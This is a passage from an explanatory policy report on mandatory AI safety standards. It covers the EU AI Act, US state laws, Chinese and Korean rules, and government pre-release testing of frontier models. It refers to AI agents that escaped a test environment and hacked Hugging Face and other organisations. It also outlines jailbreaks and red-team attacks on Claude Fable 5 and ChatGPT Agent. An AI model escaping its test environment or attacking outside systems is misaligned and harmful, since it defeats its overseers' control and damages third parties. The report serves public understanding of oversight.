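Supporters of mandatory standards can reply that many useful requirements need no new science. A law can require a developer to isolate its tests, keep logs, and make a named person responsible for stopping a test if an agent escapes, without setting a numerical limit on how dangerous a model may be. Such requirements would have addressed several of the failures before the Hugging Face break-in. But a company can follow every procedure and still produce an unsafe model, so these requirements are a reasonable start, though not a full answer.

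A related worry is that rules quickly become outdated. Juan Londoño, a technology policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, urged the Trump administration in the Washington Examiner to avoid rigid rules that could hold back the technology before people fully understand its benefits. He also warned that a government that tightens its rules in response to today's models would probably tighten them further when more powerful ones arrive.

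This is a good argument against writing technical details into a statute, which a legislature may take years to amend, but a weaker one against a law that sets a general duty and leaves an agency to update the details. Company frameworks also become outdated, and OpenAI had not updated its framework by the time it had to apply it to Astra. An agency could be even slower to make updates, particularly one with as little money as CAISI.

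Officials may also intervene without settled rules. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, federal officials in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. The group calls this a de facto licensing scheme and would replace it with a clearly defined procedure.

Cato's criticism is similar on this point. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) suggested that the administration's approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. A month later, in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) objected to the secrecy of the government's testing plans.

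The White House and some leading developers have released a voluntary document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called it in many ways a positive step, but thought it left some questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The two sides reach different conclusions because Londoño is much more favourable to self-regulation.

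### Cost and competition with China

The Trump administration's main objection is economic. According to the Associated Press, the president has resisted anything that could hinder the AI industry, which he regards as critical to global competition and the American stock market. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that some in the industry also warn that new rules could slow development and put the United States at a disadvantage to China.

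Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of Jensen Huang, describes the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia as another opponent of regulation. After Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026, Warren said he might continue to claim that the federal government should not impose meaningful regulations on his business. Huang and the heads of the leading American developers did sign the voluntary White House accord in September.

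Safeguards have drawbacks, such as the extra computing that OpenAI's monitoring needs and the obstruction of legitimate work. If a standard delayed a useful medical or security product by several months, the people the product would have helped during that time would also lose out.

The two-company example also shows why foreign competition matters. If the fine applies to A but not to B, because B is in another country, A keeps the safeguard and earns 8, while B skips it and earns 11. A national mandate can solve the problem between two American companies without solving it between an American company and a Chinese one.

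Supporters can reply that the size of the disadvantage depends on the standard. Rules on isolating tests and monitoring agents might use some of a developer's computing power, whereas a long approval process could erase its lead. Some safeguards protect that lead, since securing model weights makes them harder for a foreign rival to steal. A country can also apply its standard to foreign companies that sell there, though not easily to what they do at home. The objection is therefore a reason to choose requirements carefully and to seek agreement with other governments. It would justify having no standard only if even light requirements made developers much less competitive, which the argument about China does not establish by itself.

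Opponents also fear that large developers will shape the rules to burden smaller rivals, a form of regulatory capture.

### Is liability law enough?

If the law makes developers pay for the harm they cause, they already have a reason to prevent it, and they can choose the cheapest way to do so. On this view, the state should enforce the laws it has before adding new ones. Kevin Frazier, an adjunct research fellow at the Cato Institute, took a similar position in a statement from the institute. He backed a single federal framework under which states would continue to enforce existing laws that protect children and communities, and he argued that "the nation's AI hopes will drown in red tape" if states keep regulating AI out of fear.

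State attorneys general used existing law to respond to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI (2026) published a statement about the incident on 21 July, and by late August Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena. Other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. These actions came after the harm, but the prospect of similar action may make other developers more careful.

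Liability works less well when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose skipping a safeguard gains a company 1 unit but creates a 2 per cent chance of 100 units of harm to others. The average harm is 2 units, so society loses overall. But a company worth only 20 units can lose at most 20, or 0.4 on average, so it still gains by skipping the safeguard. Few companies could pay compensation for a disaster on the scale that OpenAI's framework calls severe.

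A victim must also be able to show who was responsible. *How to Count AIs*, a law article on AI agents, argues that the law can hold people accountable only if it can tie each of an AI's actions to a human principal, the person or organisation behind the AI. That was possible with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It would be harder with an agent run anonymously on an open-weight model.

Mandatory standards can be combined with legal liability. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that meeting a federal standard should not in itself protect a developer from lawsuits. The standard would then set a minimum, and the risk of being sued would give companies a reason to do more. Developers might object that they would pay for compliance without gaining any legal certainty.

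### Critics who want more than standards

Some critics think standards would not go far enough. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation.

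If nobody can make the next generation of models safe, a rule that allows their development under certain conditions may give false reassurance. But a halt would need most of what a mandatory standard needs, including a definition of the models it covers and a way to detect breaches. Each developer and country would also gain more from breaking a halt than from breaking a standard, so a halt would need better detection or heavier penalties.

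### Public opinion

Polls in the United States show strong support for mandatory standards, although the size of the majority depends on the question.

In a poll reported in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed it. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults in late September, after the summer's incidents, and the margin of error was 3.5 percentage points. The question is useful because it includes a drawback, though it does not specify how large the drawback would be or who would bear it.

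Respondents also care about competition. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that in the same poll 81 per cent put safety before innovation, while 69 per cent thought it important to stay ahead of China. Many people must therefore hold both views, and the poll did not show which they would put first.

A survey in March came closer to forcing that choice. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited government regulation or imposing strict regulations that might allow countries like China to take the lead. Forty-three per cent said limited regulation was the bigger risk, 33 per cent said strict regulation and 23 per cent were not sure. The lead for regulation was much smaller than in Quinnipiac's poll. This may be partly because the survey took place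 before the Hugging Face attack, but the mention of China probably matters too.

The AP-NORC poll asked people in September to rate several priorities separately. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

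Polls by advocacy groups need more caution. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 78 per cent of likely voters chose mandatory standards and 8 per cent chose no regulation. The wording favoured the standards. It described them as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the alternative placed all responsibility on users. The same survey shows how much the alternative can affect answers. Support for banning a local data centre was 57 per cent when the other choice was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38 per cent when the other choice included safeguards.

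Support also remains high when people hear both sides. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research group at the University of Maryland, gave respondents arguments for and against each policy before asking for their views. CISSM, a security studies centre at the same university, reports that 78 per cent favoured letting the government audit AI programs already in use and require companies to fix any problems. This included 82 per cent of Republicans and 78 per cent of Democrats. Overall support was 77 per cent in 2024.

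Most Americans support independent oversight of AI, but many are sceptical about letting companies write the rules. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, 89 per cent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 per cent supported federal authority to block a risky one. But 43 per cent thought regulations drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. A government that asks companies to draft its safety standards may therefore struggle to win public trust in them, even if the standards are sound.

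## What do existing laws require of AI developers?

Several governments have made parts of AI safety compulsory. Most of their laws require a developer to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. Few set a level of safety that a model must reach.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to release a model only if it refuses at least 80 per cent of known jailbreaks, and the model refuses 82 per cent. If the law requires the developer only to follow its own framework, the release is legal. If the developer had promised 95 per cent, the same release would be illegal, so the law gives developers a reason to promise less. A law that itself required 95 per cent would forbid the release whatever the developer had promised.

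Alternatively, a law can set a general duty to reduce serious risks and let an authority judge whether a company has done enough. The company still proposes how far to reduce those risks, but the authority can reject its proposal. This is roughly how the European Union regulates the most advanced models.

### The duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all developers of these models must draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The safety duties apply only to models "with systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU.

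A developer must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing such a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text, lists four further duties:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that come from developing the model
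- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The risks covered by the EU's AI Act include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). American state laws leave out the last two.

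None of the four duties contains a number, and words such as "adequate" are as vague as much of the wording in company frameworks. But under the Act, the developer does not have the final say on what those words mean. The Commission can find that a company's safeguards are too weak even if the company did everything its framework promised.

### The Code of Practice

EU legislators left the details to a Code of Practice because generative AI was still new. Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting. Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice* reported nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, industry representatives, civil society groups, academics and independent experts. Independent experts wrote the text in working groups overseen by the AI Office. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation.

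The EU published the code on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only developers of models with systemic risk need the safety and security chapter. A developer that signs up to that chapter agrees to follow a procedure:

1. It writes a safety framework, which includes the levels of risk it will accept and its reasons for choosing them.
2. It identifies the systemic risks a model could pose, then tests the model and estimates how large they are.
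3. It adds safeguards and security measures, and goes ahead only if the remaining risk is within the level it has set.
4. It sends the AI Office its framework and a report on the model.
5. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents.

These steps closely resemble OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The main difference is that a public authority receives the company's reasoning and can challenge it. The company still decides first what level of risk is acceptable.

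Drafters argued most about outside testing. The Act allows developers to do their own evaluations, but the code also requires them to use independent evaluators. Industry representatives objected that this requirement went beyond the Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". CSIS describes two exceptions to the requirement, one for models similar to a model already considered safe enough and one for developers who cannot find suitable experts.

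The first exception could matter a lot, since developers often release modest upgrades of earlier models. It would have been hard to use for GPT-6 Astra, which crossed a capability threshold that OpenAI's earlier models had not.

### What a company gains by signing

Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are mandatory. Developers that sign can use the code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, although the Commission can still find them in breach. Those that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way. The Act gives a stronger legal benefit, a presumption of conformity, to companies that follow a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once such a standard exists, it will replace the code as the main route to demonstrating compliance.

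Signing may also affect the size of a fine, because the Commission must take account of commitments made in the code.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report. The European Commission says in a Q&A on the Act that most relevant developers have signed. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign because it thought the code went beyond the Act. Meta must still meet the legal duties for any model they cover.

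### What the Commission can do

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through the AI Office, as Freshfields' *Understanding fines under the AI Act* explains. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, they begin a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

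The European Commission can start by asking a developer for information. *Article 91* requires the Commission to state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of each request, and requires the developer to supply the information.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. *Article 92* also allows tests to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the office's panel of independent scientific advisers. The European Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests.

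The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows testers to have access to a model's weights and the computers that host it, as well as every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the testers did, so that the developer cannot use the logs to learn the tests and train a model to pass them. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers during at least the previous 12 months.

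Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to take steps to comply with the Act, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask for stronger safeguards if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. If the developer offers suitable commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

A developer does not need a licence to release a model in the EU. But in an urgent case, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This requires both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

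### How large could a fine be?

The maximum in the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Take a developer with a turnover of €20 billion:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The maximum fine is therefore €600 million, forty times the €15 million figure.

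If the Commission had a 30 per cent chance of detecting a breach and always imposed the maximum fine, a breach would cost the company €180 million on average. The company would still profit from skipping a safeguard if doing so gained it more than that. Actual fines may also be well below the maximum, since the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Losing access to the European market could deter a large developer more than the fine.

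To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence could cover some mistakes by staff, such as letting a test continue after an alarm. The company has at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Companies can also face fines for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. If a regulator could punish companies only for unsafe models, it would find it very hard to prove its case against a company that withheld the evidence.

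### The first requests for information

The AI Office had been holding technical discussions with developers for a year before its powers took effect, and it says it prefers to try such discussions first. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

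One set of requests concerned safety, with questions on security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Its recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Another set, on training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in the earlier discussions.

Mätzler notes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for some other AI systems, companies can choose whether to answer a simple request. Developers of general-purpose models must respond or risk a fine.

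In September the Commission publicly linked its requests to the summer's incidents. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German article, a spokesperson said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure facilities where it could test models itself.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already volunteered documents, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Its formal powers let the office insist on more than the companies had offered.

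Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, citing people familiar with the matter. In the same article, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg added that proceedings could increase tension with the United States, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

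The AI Office may not have enough staff for this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and on complaint and whistleblower tools, which Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes. These may help the office find problems, but it still needs staff to investigate them.

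### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The case against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether the Act applied when the incidents happened. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover a model in testing.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* interpreted the rules differently. The official accepted that they do not apply during testing, but said they begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources described another possible argument, that the incidents were a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The same sources said the Commission has asked whether the breaches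 affected any EU-based organisations.

The wording of the exclusion supports the companies, especially where the model was for internal use only, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission can argue that the duty to assess risks from a model's development would mean little if the Act did not apply to anything before release. That argument is stronger for a model the developer later sold in Europe than for one it never meant to sell. Until the courts decide, it will be unclear whether Europe's main AI law covers the kind of incident that caused the most concern in 2026.

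### California's S.B. 53

California first considered a stricter law, S.B. 1047. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

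A year later, he signed S.B. 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, which safeguards it uses and how it secures its model weights. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

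The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new frontier model, and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. It must report serious incidents to the state, and it may not retaliate against staff who warn the authorities about such risks. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

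S.B. 53 legally binds a company to previously voluntary promises for as long as they remain in its framework. If a company publishes a promise to test every new model for cyber capabilities and then skips a test, the attorney general can sue. But the act does not let the attorney general sue over a weak framework, so a company that says only that it "may consider" a pause can comply without ever pausing.

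A company can also revise its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and gives its reasons. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, S.B. 53 was already in force but did not require the company to keep that promise.

The $1 million penalty is small compared with the European maximum. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005 per cent of that revenue. Repeated violations could cost more, and a public lawsuit could damage the company's reputation, but the penalty alone would not deter a company that expected to gain much from a breach.

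### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version is close to California's S.B. 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, though its general reporting deadline is shorter than California's. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike S.B. 53, the final act has no whistleblower protections, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

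New York and California both considered requiring outside evaluation but decided against it. New York's legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added it to S.B. 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text.

Illinois approved S.B. 315 in 2026 and kept a requirement that, from 2028, large developers have an independent audit every year. The law also places duties on the auditors. It otherwise resembles the laws in California and New York, and developers still write their own frameworks.

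The audit therefore addresses only part of the problem. An auditor with good access could discover that a company had failed to run the monitoring it promised. But if the law requires only that a company follow its framework, a gap like the one in OpenAI's earlier monitoring would be a breach only if the company had promised complete coverage in that framework.

CSIS concludes that the states' strictest proposals have failed, while laws that resemble existing company practice have passed. These laws are easier to pass because companies that already publish frameworks can comply cheaply. They can force less careful developers to catch up and make it harder for leading developers to abandon their promises quietly, but they do less to raise standards above what the best companies already do.

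The future of these state laws is also uncertain. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration wants Congress to override them with a single federal law. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a breach. The duties resemble the EU's, but the maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000). The government also said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

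China checks generative AI services more strictly before release. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, officials review the service before its launch, so the system works much like licensing.

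China also comes closest to setting a measurable level of safety. Under a 2024 technical document that guides the security assessments, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of questions it ought to answer. The second limit prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything.

But the document deals mainly with what a chatbot says, including political content that the state forbids. Its numerical standard is easier to enforce than a general duty, but a model could meet it and still be able to carry out a serious cyberattack. The 2023 rules also exclude models that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not have covered an internal test like OpenAI's.

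Passing a law also does not ensure that a government can check compliance. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report written mainly by researchers in China, used public information to assess how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most did relatively well on institutions but worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

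### Who does what under each law

The table shows how each law divides the work.

| Law | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Legislators set general duties, independent experts drafted the code with industry and others, and developers propose acceptable risk levels | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it has signed the code; the AI Office can also test | The AI Office | The Commission, through corrective measures and fines |
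| California's S.B. 53 | The developer, within topics set by law | The developer | No compulsory outside audit; the developer discloses whether it used outside evaluators | The attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer, within topics set by law | The developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The attorney general |
| Illinois's S.B. 315 | The developer, within topics set by law | The developer | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | State authorities |
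| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Legislators and the Ministry of Science and ICT | The developer | The ministry | The ministry, through orders and small fines |
| China's rules on generative AI | Government bodies and a national standards committee | The developer or an assessor it hires; officials can also test | The internet regulator, before public launch | The internet regulator and other authorities |

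## How do governments test models before release?

Chinese law requires companies to submit chatbots for review before public launch. Britain and the United States have no such law for frontier models, so their testing bodies rely on agreements with developers. But in June 2026 the US government used its export powers to force a model off the market three days after release, which gave every developer a strong reason to cooperate.

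### From agreement to publication

CAISI, the American testing body, announced its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. UK AISI has voluntary arrangements with several of the same companies.

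Once a developer agrees to testing, testers may need two kinds of access: a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out what it could do in the wrong hands, and a version with the safeguards switched on, to find out whether they work. NIST confirms that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI both kinds of access for its work on biological misuse, along with unreleased prototypes of the safeguards. A voluntary agreement covers only what the developer accepts, whereas the European Commission can now demand a model's weights.

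Governments usually have a few weeks to test a model before release. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

CAISI tests mainly for risks to national security. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

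The testers then report to the developer, which decides what to fix. In September 2025, OpenAI described a case in which CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser for the user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. CAISI had seen the product early but carried out this attack on the released version, so customers had already been exposed to the flaws.

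The last step is publishing the results, which has largely stopped in the United States. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put a new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. UK AISI still publishes some findings, including those on GPT-6 Astra in September.

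Without access to CAISI's reports, the public may learn the results only from the company that built the model. Anthropic wrote in June that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may be a fair summary, but outsiders can't compare it with the researchers' own words.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to set up a secret test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary process for developers.

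The secret test is a "classified benchmarking process" that the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA handles electronic intelligence and the security of government systems. Only advanced cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had modest hacking skills would not qualify. The threshold is also classified, so a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

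The voluntary process lets a developer do three things:

- ask whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October, the government's access could start on 1 September, and the public might not get the model until well after October. The developer could also offer the government three days of access, or none, because the order sets a maximum but no minimum.

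The order does not specify what should happen if the tests go badly. It gives the government no power to delay the release, and it bars officials from using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That restriction applies only to this part of the order, and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the president signed the order.

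### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work.

On 12 June at 5.21 pm, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from both models. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

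The directive used export control law, which lets the government require companies to get a licence before sharing certain technology with foreigners, even inside the United States. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned this in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they describe the directive as a significant new use of export controls. They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the law requires before an emerging technology is controlled.

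Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's answers to some of these questions. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration. At the time of the directive, the company had received only verbal evidence from the government, and the letter gave no details of the concern.

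This account comes from a company with a commercial interest in the outcome, and the government has not published its evidence. Officials may have known something that Anthropic did not. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration was worried that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse advanced models. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, removing Fable 5 did little to keep this capability from an attacker, who could have used an older model.

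The government relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, after deciding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

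According to Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Sobhan adds that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Anthropic has separately promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the testers, and computing power for the tests.

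The government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but Anthropic still faced a suspension three days later. The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on added capability because weaker models could do the same work.

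### GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber

The government used a softer form of control for OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. Before launch, the company showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities. At the government's request, it began on 26 June with a preview limited to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms the request and adds that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

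OpenAI's account does not specify whether officials could reject a partner. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer. The full release followed on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Google said on 21 July it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release. She mentions no government restriction on that model.

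| Model | What the government did | Means | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Barred foreign nationals after release | Export controls, legally binding | Off the market for nearly three weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Barred foreign nationals, then approved a list of users | Export controls, legally binding | Unavailable for two weeks, then restored in stages |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited preview | Request | General release came 13 days after the preview |
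| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Had access before release | Voluntary arrangement | No reported delay |

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

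The order describes what the framework should contain, including rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property while the government has access to a model. Almost nothing else about the framework is public. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the August meeting discussed open-source models, but gives no details. It also reports that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

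Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such important technology with secret, voluntary rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that only the participating companies would know the details. Judging by what had leaked, it said, the framework did not seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety. Londoño, at the Cato Institute, also objected to the secrecy.

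There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American officials fear most. The case for keeping the procedure secret, such as how long a review lasts and how a company can challenge the result, is much weaker. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official acknowledged this to Axios but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

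Secrecy also affects companies outside the process. A small developer that was not invited to the August meeting would find it hard to tell whether its next model might be covered, or to prepare for a review.

### Is the arrangement voluntary in practice?

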